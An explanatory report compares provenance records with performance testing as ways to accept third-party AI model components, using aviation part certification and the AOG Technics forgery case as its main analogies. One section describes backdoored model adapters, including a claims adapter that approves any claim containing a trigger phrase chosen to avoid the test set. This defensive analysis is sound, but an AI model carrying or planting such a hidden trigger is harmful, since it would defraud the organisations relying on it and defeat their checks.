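# Provenance versus Performance Testing for Third-Party AI Model Components

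## What is being accepted, and what are the two ways to vouch for it?

A third-party AI model component is a part of an AI system that one organisation makes and another builds into its own product. It may be a set of model weights, a fine-tuned model, an adapter or a dataset. Whoever adopts one (the "buyer" in this report, though most of these files are free) has to decide whether it is fit to use, and can do so in two ways. The buyer can examine the component's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and what people did to it. Or the buyer can use conformance testing, which measures the component against a written specification and ignores its origin. Conformance testing may include tests of performance, or how well the component does its job, but a performance test counts towards conformance only when the specification states the required result.

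Most buyers will want some provenance evidence and some performance testing. Deciding how much to rely on each is hard, because a component can work badly despite a spotless history or pass every test even though its origin is unknown.

### The four kinds of component

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training sets them by repeatedly adjusting them against example data. An engineer cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weight file. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, attributes this to knowledge being spread across countless connections, with no particular location in memory.

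A base model is the product of the first and most expensive round of training, which uses very large bodies of text or images. Alibaba, Meta, Google and DeepSeek publish the weights of some of their base models. These models are called open-weight because the weights are public, but the training data often stays private. A fine-tune is a base model trained further on new data, and it is a complete model of the same size as the original. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing, and it matters most to buyers who do their own fine-tuning.

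Most of this material is hosted on Hugging Face. The company reported 13 million users, over 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025, and over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts there (Hugging Face, 2026). By August 2026, the site had 2.96 million model repositories and a million datasets, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. About 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

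The people who adapt models are often not the people who trained them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries who fine-tune base models, build adapters for them, or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. An adapted model can itself be adapted many times. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 descendants of one IBM language model, spread over five generations counting the original.

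Even the number of descendants is uncertain. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report from the same week, quoted by Constellation Research. The two presumably count differently. In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag, which is a label on the model's page that anyone can type.

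### Why an adapter is so small

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in big rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in it. LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The adapted matrix is

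W' = W + BA

BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. (The original method also multiplies BA by a fixed constant, which makes no difference here.) Storing B and A takes only r(d + k) numbers, while storing W takes dk. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, B and A together have 98,304.

This works because the change a model needs for one task seems to be much simpler than the model itself. Hu and colleagues hypothesized this, and in their experiments LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several models. On GPT-3, where they adapted only some of the matrices, the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A firm could therefore store the base model and a hundred adapters in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full fine-tunes.

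So one person can train an adapter on modest hardware and share it easily. An adapter does nothing by itself, and adding the same B and A to a different W gives a different model, so any evidence about an adapter is evidence about the adapter and W together. Anyone can also do the addition once, save W' and publish it as an ordinary full-size model. The size and shape of that file don't show that an adapter was used.

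### Two questions about one download

Suppose an insurer wants to sort incoming claims into those to pay at once, those to send to an adjuster and those to pass to the fraud team. Its engineers find an adapter for an open-weight model on a public hub, and the adapter's maker says it does exactly this. The download comes with a model card (the hub's standard description page), a digital signature and benchmark scores.

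The provenance question is "where did this come from and what was done to it?" The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *provenance* in its glossary of security terms as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. For the insurer's adapter, a full answer would name the exact version of the base model, the dataset, the training code and settings, the person who ran the training, and everyone who has altered or re-uploaded the file since.

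Buyers rarely get anything like that. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the 1.86 million models they looked at, and half of those cards had 238 words or fewer. On average, a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Buyers notice the gap too. At a workshop for Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of participants described their organisation's view of its own AI supply chain as limited or partial, though the group was small (18 people filled in the survey beforehand).

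The conformance question is whether a component does what its specification says. NIST states that there can be no conformance testing if nobody has stated the requirements. A benchmark score such as "91% on a public claims dataset" becomes a conformance result only once somebody has written down what score is good enough, on which kinds of claims, and which errors are unacceptable however rare. Even then, according to the *Glossary of Conformance Terminology* from the standards body OASIS, testing that looks for errors can demonstrate only non-conformance. An adapter that sends a serious injury claim straight to payment has failed, but a thousand tries without that mistake don't prove that it conforms.

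### Hashes and signatures

Provenance relies heavily on two tools from cryptography. The first is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that depends on the whole file. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* entry, an approved function should make it infeasible to find either a file that produces a string chosen in advance or two different files that produce the same string. So if the insurer computes the hash of its download and gets the string that the maker published, the download is identical to the maker's file, bit for bit.

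A digital signature ties the file to somebody's key. The signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Chen, Moody and colleagues list three purposes in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*: detecting unauthorised changes, authenticating the signer, and letting the recipient prove to a third party that this signer did sign. An attestation is a statement, signed in the same way, about how someone made or checked the file, such as "I trained this adapter on that dataset".

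None of this shows whether the adapter is any good, since even a terrible adapter can carry a valid signature. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also points out that developers rarely bind their claims about training data, code and security scans to the files those claims describe. The insurer's signature may well cover the adapter but not the model card, in which case anyone who can edit the card can change its claims without invalidating the signature.

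### Three things that can be wrong

An honest defect is a fault that nobody intended. For example, the adapter might misread flood claims from one country because its maker trained it on motor claims from another. The Coalition for Secure AI is concerned about honest defects as well as malicious ones, because developers with little awareness of security make models that are later used in banking or health systems.

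A component has a false identity when it is not what its label says. The adapter might be an older version under a new number, a copy of someone else's work, or an upload from a stranger using a name that resembles a known firm's. In 2022, attackers put a package called "torchtriton" on the main public index of Python software, where it passed for a genuine part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and stole data from the machines of people who installed it. That package was malicious, but a mislabelled component need not be. A mislabelled adapter can sort claims well, and the insurer would still be wrong about its licence, its training data and whom to call when it breaks.

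Deliberate sabotage means someone has built the harm in. For weights, the most important form is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored claims adapter might sort every ordinary claim correctly but approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. The saboteur can be the maker, someone who poisoned the maker's dataset, or an insider with access to the stored weights. In the last two cases, the maker may sign the result in good faith.

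If an honest defect causes errors on a fraction p of claims, the chance that n randomly drawn test claims all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a defect that affects one claim in a hundred, 300 tests miss it about 5% of the time, and 3,000 tests practically never do. More testing gives more confidence because an honest defect, unlike a backdoor, has no connection to the choice of test.

An adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the test and shapes the component to pass it, breaks that connection. An attacker who knows which claims are in the test can choose a trigger phrase that appears in none of them, and the insurer is then certain to miss it, whether it runs 300 tests or 3 million. Keeping the test claims secret offers only limited protection, because the attacker can pick a phrase so unusual that no random sample would include it. The insurer can still learn a good deal from a pass about how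 the component handles ordinary claims, but almost nothing about how it handles the one input the attacker cares about.

Hashes don't have this weakness. An attacker who knows exactly how the hash function works still can't feasibly make a second file that matches, because cryptographers designed the function to resist attack. But a matching hash proves only that two files are the same. If the file already had a backdoor when the maker published it, the insurer's copy has it too. Tan and colleagues accept this limit for their own system, which checks signatures and scans files before letting a component in. They do not claim completeness against adaptive attackers, and they say that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. Attackers can also forge provenance, which is on the same list of threats.

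### What the insurer knows

| What came with the adapter | What the insurer can take from it | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The file | Its hash, so that it can recognise this exact file again | What the numbers in it do |
| The signature | The holder of a certain key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Who holds the key, and whether that person trained the adapter or only uploaded it |
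| The model card | What someone wrote about the base model, the training data and the intended use | Whether any of it is true, and whether the signature covers it |
| The benchmark scores | How well the maker reports that the adapter did on a public test | Whether the scores came from this file, and how it would do on the insurer's own claims |

The insurer can easily close some of these gaps by rerunning the benchmark or trying the adapter on a few thousand old claims whose correct handling it already knows. It needs the maker's help to close others, such as not knowing what was in the training data. It has not yet written a specification, so it has some encouraging numbers but no conformance test.

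Aviation and software have both dealt with this problem for longer. Airlines fit parts that they did not make and cannot fully judge by looking, and a bad part can do great harm. Regulators have set out several routes to acceptance, which rely on paperwork and testing in different proportions. Software is technically closer to AI models. A weight file is a string of bytes that can be copied perfectly and sent over the same networks as any program, so hashes, signatures and attestations work for it almost unchanged. Neither comparison is exact. Unlike a bolt, a model can contain behavior that appears only when it receives a trigger phrase. A programmer who distrusts a piece of software can, with enough patience, read its source code, but a model's weights cannot be read in that way.

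## How does aviation decide that a replacement part may be fitted?

An aircraft part is airworthy if it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A genuine fuel pump may fail the second condition if it has been under salt water. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the people who fit parts rely on documents, tests or both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) insists much more on documents.

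### From approved design to fitted part

Suppose an airline needs a new fuel pump for one of its jets. The evidence for that pump begins years earlier, when the manufacturer submits the jet's design to the regulator and gets a type certificate for it. The approved design includes drawings, dimensions, tolerances (how far a dimension may vary), materials, manufacturing processes and any limit on how long a part may stay in service. The regulator separately approves the factory's quality system, once the manufacturer has shown that the system will produce parts that match the design. The factory then inspects its own pumps and may not release one that isn't airworthy.

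The factory, or someone the regulator has authorised, can then sign a release certificate, FAA Form 8130-3 in the US or EASA Form 1 in Europe. For a new part, it confirms that the part was made under an approved production system. Repair shops use the same form to return a used part to service, but sign on the right-hand side instead of the left. *Approved Parts and Their Documentation* (2025), a set of slides from the Aviation Suppliers Association, the trade body for parts distributors, says that European manufacturers must issue a Form 1 for their new parts, while the American form is optional. Many older American parts never had one.

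The signature on a release certificate is harder to check than a digital signature. After the parts dealer AOG Technics used altered certificates, the Aviation Suppliers Association advised buyers to compare each form with the purchase order and the part itself. If the FAA has delegated the signing to an individual, the buyer can look up that person's name, but the search leaves out people who have since retired. There is no public list of people who sign for manufacturers.

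When the pump arrives, the airline carries out a receiving inspection. The inspector checks that the part and serial numbers match the papers, looks for damage, and finds out whether any airworthiness directive (a mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition) applies to it. The FAA's *Guide for Developing a Receiving Inspection System for Aircraft Parts and Materials* (2024) recommends different paperwork for different sellers. A packing slip may be enough for a pump that comes directly from a certified factory, but a distributor should be able to trace the pump to an approved source. If the papers are missing, the airline keeps the pump apart from usable stock until someone settles its status.

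The installer, who may be a mechanic, a repair station or the airline itself, makes the final decision. US rules require the installer to leave the aircraft "at least equal to its original or properly altered condition". Even a perfect certificate doesn't guarantee that, and the FAA's *Eligibility, Quality, and Identification of Aeronautical Replacement Parts* (2018) states that a tag "does not approve the installation of a part". The pump might still be the wrong one for this model of jet, or its internal seals might have perished on a shelf.

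### Two routes for an outside manufacturer

An airline doesn't have to buy a replacement pump from the original maker. Another company can make and sell one under a parts manufacturer approval, which requires it to satisfy the FAA about both the pump's design and the factory. Under a single clause of the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the applicant had to submit test reports and computations showing that the design met the airworthiness requirements, unless it could show that the design was identical to one that a type certificate already covered. The FAA's *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023), which instructs the agency's own engineers, still allows both routes.

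A company with a licence from the original maker can submit the licence agreement. Without one, it is hard to show that the two designs are identical. They must match in every dimension, tolerance, material, process and specification, and the FAA excuses only cosmetic differences such as colour. In practice, the applicant needs the original drawings and production specifications. Applicants therefore use documents to show identicality, but these documents describe a design, not the history of any one part.

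An applicant who claims that a replacement part is identical to the original must show more than matching dimensions. A company that buys twenty genuine bushings (small metal sleeves) and measures them to a thousandth of a millimetre still doesn't know how far the original maker lets the size vary, how it hardened the metal, or which batches it rejected. Laboratory analysis can recover some of this, but the FAA considers it unlikely that an applicant could ever show in this way that tolerances, processes and specifications are the same. Its engineers must reject any application that relies solely on reverse engineering to show that a part is identical, and point the applicant towards tests.

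Even the original drawing can leave out part of the standard. Some drawings carry a note that parts must match samples approved by a company's engineering department, or that every source from raw stock to finished part needs approval. An applicant who can't supply the missing information has to take the test route too.

The FAA's *2019 PMA 101 Workshop* (2019) describes reverse engineering as the typical source of the design on that route. The applicant takes apart enough genuine samples to capture the variation between production lots and suppliers, analyses the metal, heat treatment and coatings, and designs its own part from the results. The part's tolerances can't go beyond the smallest and largest dimensions measured unless the applicant can justify the excess. The applicant then has to show that the part is equivalent to the original or that it meets the airworthiness requirements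 directly, and most applicants do some of both.

Basic engineering analysis is often enough to compare a replacement part with the original. For complex designs, the applicant may have to test the two parts side by side in real or closely simulated operating conditions. For turbine blades and vanes, the FAA's *Comparative Method to Show Equivalent Vibratory Stresses and High Cycle Fatigue Capability* (2009) explains how to compare vibration and fatigue. The applicant also has to work out how the part's failure would affect the surrounding assembly, and then the aircraft.

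An identical copy of a part has the same faults as the original, so the FAA looks at the original's service record. If an airworthiness directive is taking the original out of service, the agency also rejects the copy unless the applicant can show that it won't cause the same unsafe condition.

Both routes require an approved factory. Tests on a few pumps are evidence about the next ten thousand only if the factory keeps making them the same way, and the FAA relies on the factory's quality system to ensure that. Model weights avoid this problem because tests of one file apply to every exact copy.

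### The "acceptable parts" list

Some parts can go onto an aircraft without a production approval. The FAA calls them acceptable parts, and its 2018 circular lists five kinds:

- standard parts, such as nuts and bolts, that conform to an established industry or US specification
- parts that an owner or operator produces for its own aircraft and shows to conform to FAA-approved data
- parts that suitably certificated people, with authority to determine conformity to the approved design, have inspected and tested
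- parts that a qualified business with a quality system makes and uses up in the course of a repair
- commercial parts, which appear on an FAA-approved list in the design holder's maintenance instructions.

Standard parts are the closest aviation comes to acceptance by specification. The specification must be public, so that anyone may make the part, and must contain everything a manufacturer needs to make it and show that it conforms. A bolt can therefore arrive with little more than a statement naming its manufacturer and the standard it meets. But the specification also covers how the bolt is made, so a buyer who pulls one until it breaks has checked only some of the requirements.

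The FAA goes further for simple electrical parts. An installer can replace a resistor, capacitor, diode or transistor with another that tests show to meet its published performance specification, as long as the equipment works as well as it did before. This doesn't apply if the equipment's maker has given the part a special part number. The agency also excludes integrated circuits, including memories and processors, because of their "highly specialized functionality". That seems sensible, because an engineer can write down nearly everything a resistor has to do, which is much harder for a processor. A language model is surely closer to the processor.

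The entry for inspected and tested parts is the one that most clearly allows a test to replace missing papers. The tester must still show that the part conforms to the approved design, not just that it works, and so needs access to that design. The FAA treats parts whose markings have worn off similarly. *Part Markers Take Notice*, a notice from ARSA, the repair stations' trade association, says that such a part isn't automatically unairworthy and that a mechanic may be able to identify it from the parts catalogue or by checking how it functions.

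### Do the papers have to go back to the factory?

Some buyers demand "back-to-birth" traceability, meaning an unbroken set of records from the factory to the present. Jason Dickstein, general counsel of the Aviation Suppliers Association, argues in Aviation Maintenance Magazine that US law doesn't require this. In Dickstein's view, losing a part's records doesn't change whether it is airworthy, but makes airworthiness harder to prove. The installer can measure the part's dimensions and the properties of its metal, or rely on someone else's record that it came from an approved factory. On this view, documents are one kind of evidence, and the FAA's rules specify the result an installer must achieve but not the evidence needed to show it.

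The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* (2019) reports that the FAA's lawyers issued at least three opinions between 1992 and 2009 saying that back-to-birth traceability is not required. Federal agencies also need clearance for a record-keeping requirement before they can penalise anyone for not meeting it, and this one has never been cleared. The bulletin also argues that even complete records are of limited use for a cheap part with no serial number, because it is difficult to prove that they belong to that part. It adds that bogus paperwork is much easier to make than bogus parts, so demanding more paperwork is a poor defence against counterfeiters.

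The association represents distributors, who may hold old stock with incomplete papers and who lose sales if buyers insist on records that never existed. Its legal argument is still sound, because the FAA's list of acceptable parts includes tested ones. Its practical argument is weaker. Dickstein concedes in the slides that the alternatives to documents can be "resource-intensive", and a mechanic fitting one fuel pump will not set up a metallurgy laboratory to test it. Papers are easy to forge, but that does not mean a buyer is safer with fewer of them.

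The FAA's advice to installers, under the heading "Know your suppliers", also favors provenance. A distributor can't certify that a part is airworthy unless it holds a production approval itself, so the FAA tells installers to ask for documents that trace the part to a manufacturer that does. If an uncertificated seller certifies that it is shipping the correct part, this means only that the part number matches the order. The FAA worries that a suspect part can look as good as an approved one even though its maker skipped the heat treatment, the plating or a required test. Knowing which factory made a part isn't enough, because when parts fail inspection, manufacturers sometimes sell them as scrap without first destroying them.

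EASA leaves the installer less choice. Most new parts need a Form 1 or an equivalent certificate, and the Aviation Suppliers Association quotes European guidance that a component should typically count as "unsalvageable" if nobody can retrieve its maintenance records or trace it to its manufacturer. Unsalvageable components may not return to the supply chain. A pump with lost records might therefore be a candidate for testing under US rules but have to be scrapped under European ones.

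When a new part lacks a release certificate from its manufacturer, American repair shops that also hold EASA approval can use purchase orders, shipping documents, markings or design data instead, according to AviationPros' *ARSA Tool Supports Traceability and Conformity for US-EU Bilateral Compliance*. The shops must still show both that the part came from an approved manufacturer and that it conforms to an approved design.

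### Life-limited parts

The two sides are much closer on life-limited parts, which have to come off the aircraft after a set number of hours or cycles, whatever their apparent condition. Many are rotating engine parts, for which a cycle is roughly one flight. Each cycle loads and unloads the metal and brings it a little closer to cracking, possibly long before any crack forms.

Suppose the limit for a turbine disk is 20,000 cycles, and a dealer has two disks, one that has done 2,000 cycles and one that has done 19,900. Both can have the same dimensions and composition and pass an inspection for cracks, even though one has 18,000 cycles left and the other has 100. Running a disk until it breaks would show how much life it had left, but would also destroy it. Manufacturers do run fatigue tests, which the FAA calls "typically essential", but they do so to set the limit for the whole design.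 Only the records show how many cycles a particular disk has done.

The FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life-Limited Aircraft Parts* (2000) reported that accident investigations and routine surveillance had found installed parts that were past their life limits, and that poor documentation could mislead an installer about how much life a part had left. It proposed requiring anyone who removes a life-limited part to control it, for example by marking it with its accumulated use, locking it away or destroying it. The agency preferred marks to tags because a mark is more likely to stay on the part. A rule requiring such controls has applied to parts removed since April 2002.

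The Aviation Suppliers Association acknowledges that back-to-birth records are the commercial norm for these parts, but adds that the FAA's 1992 legal opinion said they were not required even here. Under the 2018 circular, historical records should clearly establish the part's hours and cycles. A buyer would probably need most of the part's history to trust those totals.

*Undocumented Parts* (Whitehead, 1998) describes a Canadian proposal to let specially authorised repair organisations test and recertify parts that lacked papers. Someone with at least five years' experience of certifying such work would have to sign the recertification. Life-limited parts were not eligible. For all other parts, the general principle was that the evaluator had to assume the worst wherever there was no firm evidence. For instance, turbine blades of unknown origin might have been in an engine that overheated,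 so the evaluator would have to reject them unless a valid test could rule this out. A part with a life limit in one type of aircraft but not in another would be treated as having come from the type with the limit.

This seems a better guide than any fixed list of parts. It requires the buyer to consider the worst that could have happened to the part and whether a test would detect it. A buyer can consider the same things for a model from an unknown uploader.

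### The plan for parts without papers

In November 1993 the FAA asked an advisory committee what to do about parts that were already in stock but lacked acceptable papers. It wanted to settle how much testing could make up for missing documents. According to the committee's file, the FAA's *Acceptability of Aircraft Parts*, an FAA lawyer advised that a manufacturer without a production approval could make an airworthy part, although making it would break the rules. A missing approval therefore didn't prove that a part was unairworthy, so it made sense to examine the part itself.

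Under the July 1994 draft, whoever held the parts would first try to reassemble the missing records. If they could not, the next step would depend on the consequences of the part failing in use.

| Kind of part | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Standard part, or one that an operator made for its own aircraft | No further review |
| Failure would be minor | Visual comparison with design data and approved samples, and a check of form, fit and function |
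| Failure would be major | Checks of dimensions, materials, assembly and test procedures, with sampling allowed for uniform lots |
| Failure would be catastrophic | Test and inspection of every single part |
| Life-limited, or critical to a helicopter's ability to land without power | Scrap |

Under the sampling rule, the whole lot would be rejected if the sample contained a single defective part. Even so, if one part in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 125 contains no bad ones about 28% of the time. That is presumably why the draft didn't allow sampling for parts whose failure could bring down the aircraft. For those parts, it also suggested asking the original manufacturer for help, since the manufacturer might know of important characteristics missing from the data available to others.

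The committee voted on 7 February 1995, with nine in favour, three against and three abstaining, which fell short of the consensus it needed. Every manufacturer on it voted no or abstained. They said they could probably agree if the FAA explained its overall approach to surplus parts, enforcement and helicopters. (Manufacturers also sell new parts in competition with old stock, so the distributors were not the only ones with something at stake.)

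The FAA asked for public comments anyway in its *Proposed Advisory Circular (AC) on Determining Disposition of Undocumented Parts and Appliances* (1995). In February 1996 it told the committee that it would resolve those comments while developing the final version, but it seems never to have published one. The agency's index entry, *Acceptability of Aircraft Parts Complete File* (1993), lists the task as "Closed", and the agency's 2024 receiving-inspection guide lists no related circular on undocumented parts. An American installer can still accept a part based on inspection and tests, but without the committee's graded scale for deciding how much testing is enough.

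## What do counterfeit cases show about papers and about tests?

AOG Technics, a small British parts dealer, sold 60,234 aircraft engine parts with forged release certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. Airlines and repair shops fitted many of them because the certificates looked genuine. Buyers of microchips and of heparin, a blood thinner, could also rely on laboratory tests, but some fakes passed those.

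### The AOG Technics fraud

Jose Zamora set up AOG in 2015 and was its only director and shareholder. The company was a broker dealing mainly in parts for the CFM56, an engine that powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. CFM International, a joint venture between Safran and GE Aerospace, makes the engine. On 23 February 2026 a London court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison for fraudulent trading. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Picken* (Picken, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case.

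Most of the parts were small, such as nuts, bolts, seals and washers, but some were blades. Fifty customers paid about £6.9 million for them, or roughly £115 a part, and these sales made up 90% of AOG's revenue. The payroll listed Zamora, his then wife, her brother and the family nanny. Customers also received emails from a quality manager, a quality director and an accounts manager who seem not to have existed.

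Zamora got copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates from an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP and altered them. Later he made his own, which Picken described as "almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates". He also forged supporting papers, including 93 memos that appeared to show AOG buying parts directly from Safran. A buyer who compared a certificate with its memo would have found that they agreed, because Zamora had produced both.

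Even companies that run their own engine shops received the parts. TAP's maintenance division, which has one, bought more than 34,000 of them. CFM admitted in October 2023 that some had reached its own repair shops, according to Insurance Journal's *Jet Engine Maker CFM Says Suspect Parts Reached its Own Repair Shops* (2023). A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) found it disturbing that sophisticated customers had not vetted the supplier properly. That criticism is reasonable, since a little digging might have shown that the supplier's quality director was invented, but it is harder to blame customers for failing to spot the forgeries by eye.

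### One question to the engine maker

The fraud lasted four and a half years and was then exposed in about three weeks. Since February 2023, TAP had been discussing with CFM how to configure certain dampers in the engine's low-pressure turbine. Those dampers had come from the manufacturer, and TAP wasn't initially trying to check a certificate. Around 21 June, TAP mentioned that it had also received some dampers from AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate, and passed on the details. The reply was that the named signatory was not a Safran employee.

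When TAP contacted AOG, it received a reply in the name of the fictitious quality director, saying it was "imperative" for TAP to return the parts for inspection. TAP kept them in quarantine instead. On 5 July the manufacturer confirmed that the certificate and the shipping memo were forged, and a week later it confirmed that the certificates for TAP's other AOG parts were forged too. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* gives a shorter version, in which an airline contacts Safran to check that a part is authentic. This makes the discovery sound more deliberate than it was.

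Safran could find the problem without examining a damper because it knew who worked for it. AOG's customers couldn't tell that from a certificate, but they could have asked at any time, since an organisation that issues a certificate has to keep a copy and put a unique tracking number on it. Investigators found 197 false certificates on Zamora's devices, and he had used some of the certificates for several sales. A couple of hundred enquiries might therefore have covered the papers for 60,000 parts, though the first would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

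In its August 2023 alert, *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, the European regulator EASA told owners, repairers and distributors to ask the organisation named on each certificate whether it had issued that certificate.

In *Combating Counterfeit and Fraudulent Aircraft Parts* (Careless, 2026), Roei Ganzarski, who heads a company that sells technology for identifying individual parts, said in an interview that a repair shop typically doesn't contact the issuer when it receives a part with an apparently valid certificate. Jason Dickstein of the Aviation Suppliers Association was more positive about the industry's habits, and described helping a New York prosecutor's office with some suspicious paperwork. Dickstein happened to know one of the people who had signed it, so he called him and read out the work order number. The man looked it up and said the document was wrong. This is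 a good method, but a buyer who doesn't know the signatory needs another way to reach the right person.

Asking the issuer can also mislead the buyer. If a seller attaches an unaltered copy of a genuine certificate to a different part of the same type, the issuer will truthfully confirm that it issued the certificate. Serial numbers help prevent this, but many small parts don't have them. Hashes avoid this problem for model files because a hash identifies the exact file, but a signature made with an unknown key is about as useful as one from an unknown person.

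### Were the parts airworthy?

Zamora pleaded guilty, but said in a written statement that he had believed all the parts were airworthy, that he knew of no safety problem with any of them, and that he had expected buyers to do their own checks.

Picken answered that nobody could know whether the parts were sound. Without genuine documents from inspectors who had verified the parts, nobody could confirm that they met all the requirements for a release certificate. Nor could anyone tell whether they were brand new, or whether later inspections would have caught a fault. The judge did not have to take the matter further, because the sentence depended on Zamora's culpability and the size of the losses, and the disputed claims affected neither.

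This is clearly right as a statement about certificates, because no measurement of a bolt can reveal who made or released it. But a laboratory could still have learned a lot about whether the bolts were safe. With Safran's drawings and some genuine bolts for comparison, it could have checked dimensions, alloy, hardness and coating, looked for signs of earlier use, and pulled a few until they broke. Such tests might settle nearly everything that matters about a washer, but they would settle less about a used turbine blade, because its remaining life may not show up in them.

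The bigger difficulty is that no one could verify that AOG's parts shared an origin, so a test of one bolt was poor evidence about the next. Each part, or at least each batch with a credible shared history, would have needed its own tests.

What has come out about the parts since then is contradictory:

- Clyde & Co's *Aircraft Parts Fraud* (2024), a law firm's briefing, took the view that they did not appear to be fake, only older than indicated, and that investigators had flagged no life-limited parts.
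- Zamora told investigators in 2023 that AOG had sometimes sold parts as the original manufacturer's "when that was not the case".
- Dickstein told Careless that at least some of the parts were stolen, and that AOG seemed to be selling them as what they really were, with false papers to hide the theft.

All three accounts could be true of different parts. Prosecutors in Portugal support the theft account. In May 2026 they charged three alleged accomplices, and the Ministério Público's announcement, *Associação criminosa, atentado contra a segurança de transporte por ar*, alleges that insiders took parts from the stocks of TAP and another Portuguese airline, Hi Fly. TAP's maintenance division was one of AOG's customers, so if the prosecutors are right, TAP may have bought back some of its own parts.

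The same announcement describes what seems to be the only published examination of the parts. According to the English version in Lusa's *Three accused of air safety threat for sale of uncertified plane parts* (2026), experts from the Portuguese Air Force concluded that a "high number" of the parts "presented risks classified as high or medium" for use in working engines. This counts against Zamora's claim, but it is hard to tell how much, because the prosecutors didn't publish how many parts the experts examined, how many did badly or what method they used. The experts may have found cracks and bad metal, or they may have rated parts as risky because nobody knew where the parts had been. The three defendants were awaiting trial when the prosecutors announced the charges.

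According to Fortune, EASA had heard of no problems caused by the parts as of September 2023. That is mildly reassuring, but aircraft operators were already removing the parts by then, and some kinds of damage take years to show.

### The cost of not knowing

Picken put the losses at £39.3 million. That figure comes from companies that accounted for only about £4.38 million of AOG's sales, so it works out at roughly nine pounds lost for every pound of parts. (The defence warned that some losses might have been counted twice.)

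American Airlines, which had never dealt with AOG directly, bore most of the loss. It found suspect parts in 28 engines and put its costs at $29.2 million. The biggest item was $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines, followed by $11.8 million for labour and materials. TAP's costs came to about €6.6 million, nearly half of that for profitable work it turned away while fixing engines.

None of this required a part to fail. EASA had recommended that operators replace any installed part that had a false certificate. For parts still on the shelf, it asked only for quarantine until somebody could determine whether they were eligible, which left some room for testing. Testing installed parts would rarely have made sense, because once a mechanic has opened an engine to reach a £115 seal, fitting a new one is surely cheaper than proving the old one is good.

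This is also why sellers of cheap parts can do so much damage with bad papers. An email might have been enough to check the certificate before installation, but American found out afterwards, which cost it about a million dollars an engine.

### What the industry changed

Airbus, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Safran, StandardAero, American, Delta and United formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition to keep unapproved parts out. Its October 2024 report made 13 recommendations, which GE Aerospace's *Coalition Delivers Report to Help Prevent Future Unapproved Parts* (2024) groups under three headings: stronger accreditation of vendors, digital documents and signatures, and better traceability of parts. All three headings are about improving provenance rather than testing more parts. The coalition evidently thought that the papers had failed because they were easy to forge, and that the solution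 was to improve them.

A year later the coalition surveyed its members and others in the industry about the five recommendations meant for the first two years. The results appear in GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025):

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Now use suppliers that meet voluntary accreditation standards | 90% |
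| Have strengthened training, or are doing so | Nearly 90% |
| Have taken action to move towards digital certificates and other verification tools | 70% |
| Intend to do so in the coming years | The remaining 30% |

These figures are encouraging, but "taken action to move towards" could mean anything from a working system to a few meetings. Companies that join or answer a survey like this are also probably keener than average.

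In the most relevant change, GE said it would give its repair shops a tool that verifies the identity, employment and authority of the person who signed a certificate. The same check exposed AOG, but the tool would make it routine, so it wouldn't depend on somebody asking about dampers.

A digital certificate can describe the wrong part. Ganzarski told Careless that "a perfectly secured digital record of a lie is still a lie". He has an interest in saying so, because he sells a rival method that identifies each part by photographing its fine surface detail. But Dickstein, who likes digital records, has the same worry about parts without serial numbers. He added that photographic methods are expensive because they need consistent camera angles and very high resolution.

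In late January 2026, thieves in Spain stole all 12 containers of a consignment of worn-out engine parts by impersonating the company hired to destroy them. Three of the containers held critical or life-limited parts, according to EASA's *Theft of Turbofan Engine Parts before Mutilation*, and the agency expects that the thieves may offer the parts for sale. Dickstein estimates that about 90% of the stolen parts have no serial number. The parts are genuine, so a test that only establishes who made them would pass them all. A buyer would need to test for wear and damage, or to know that the parts were due to be scrapped.

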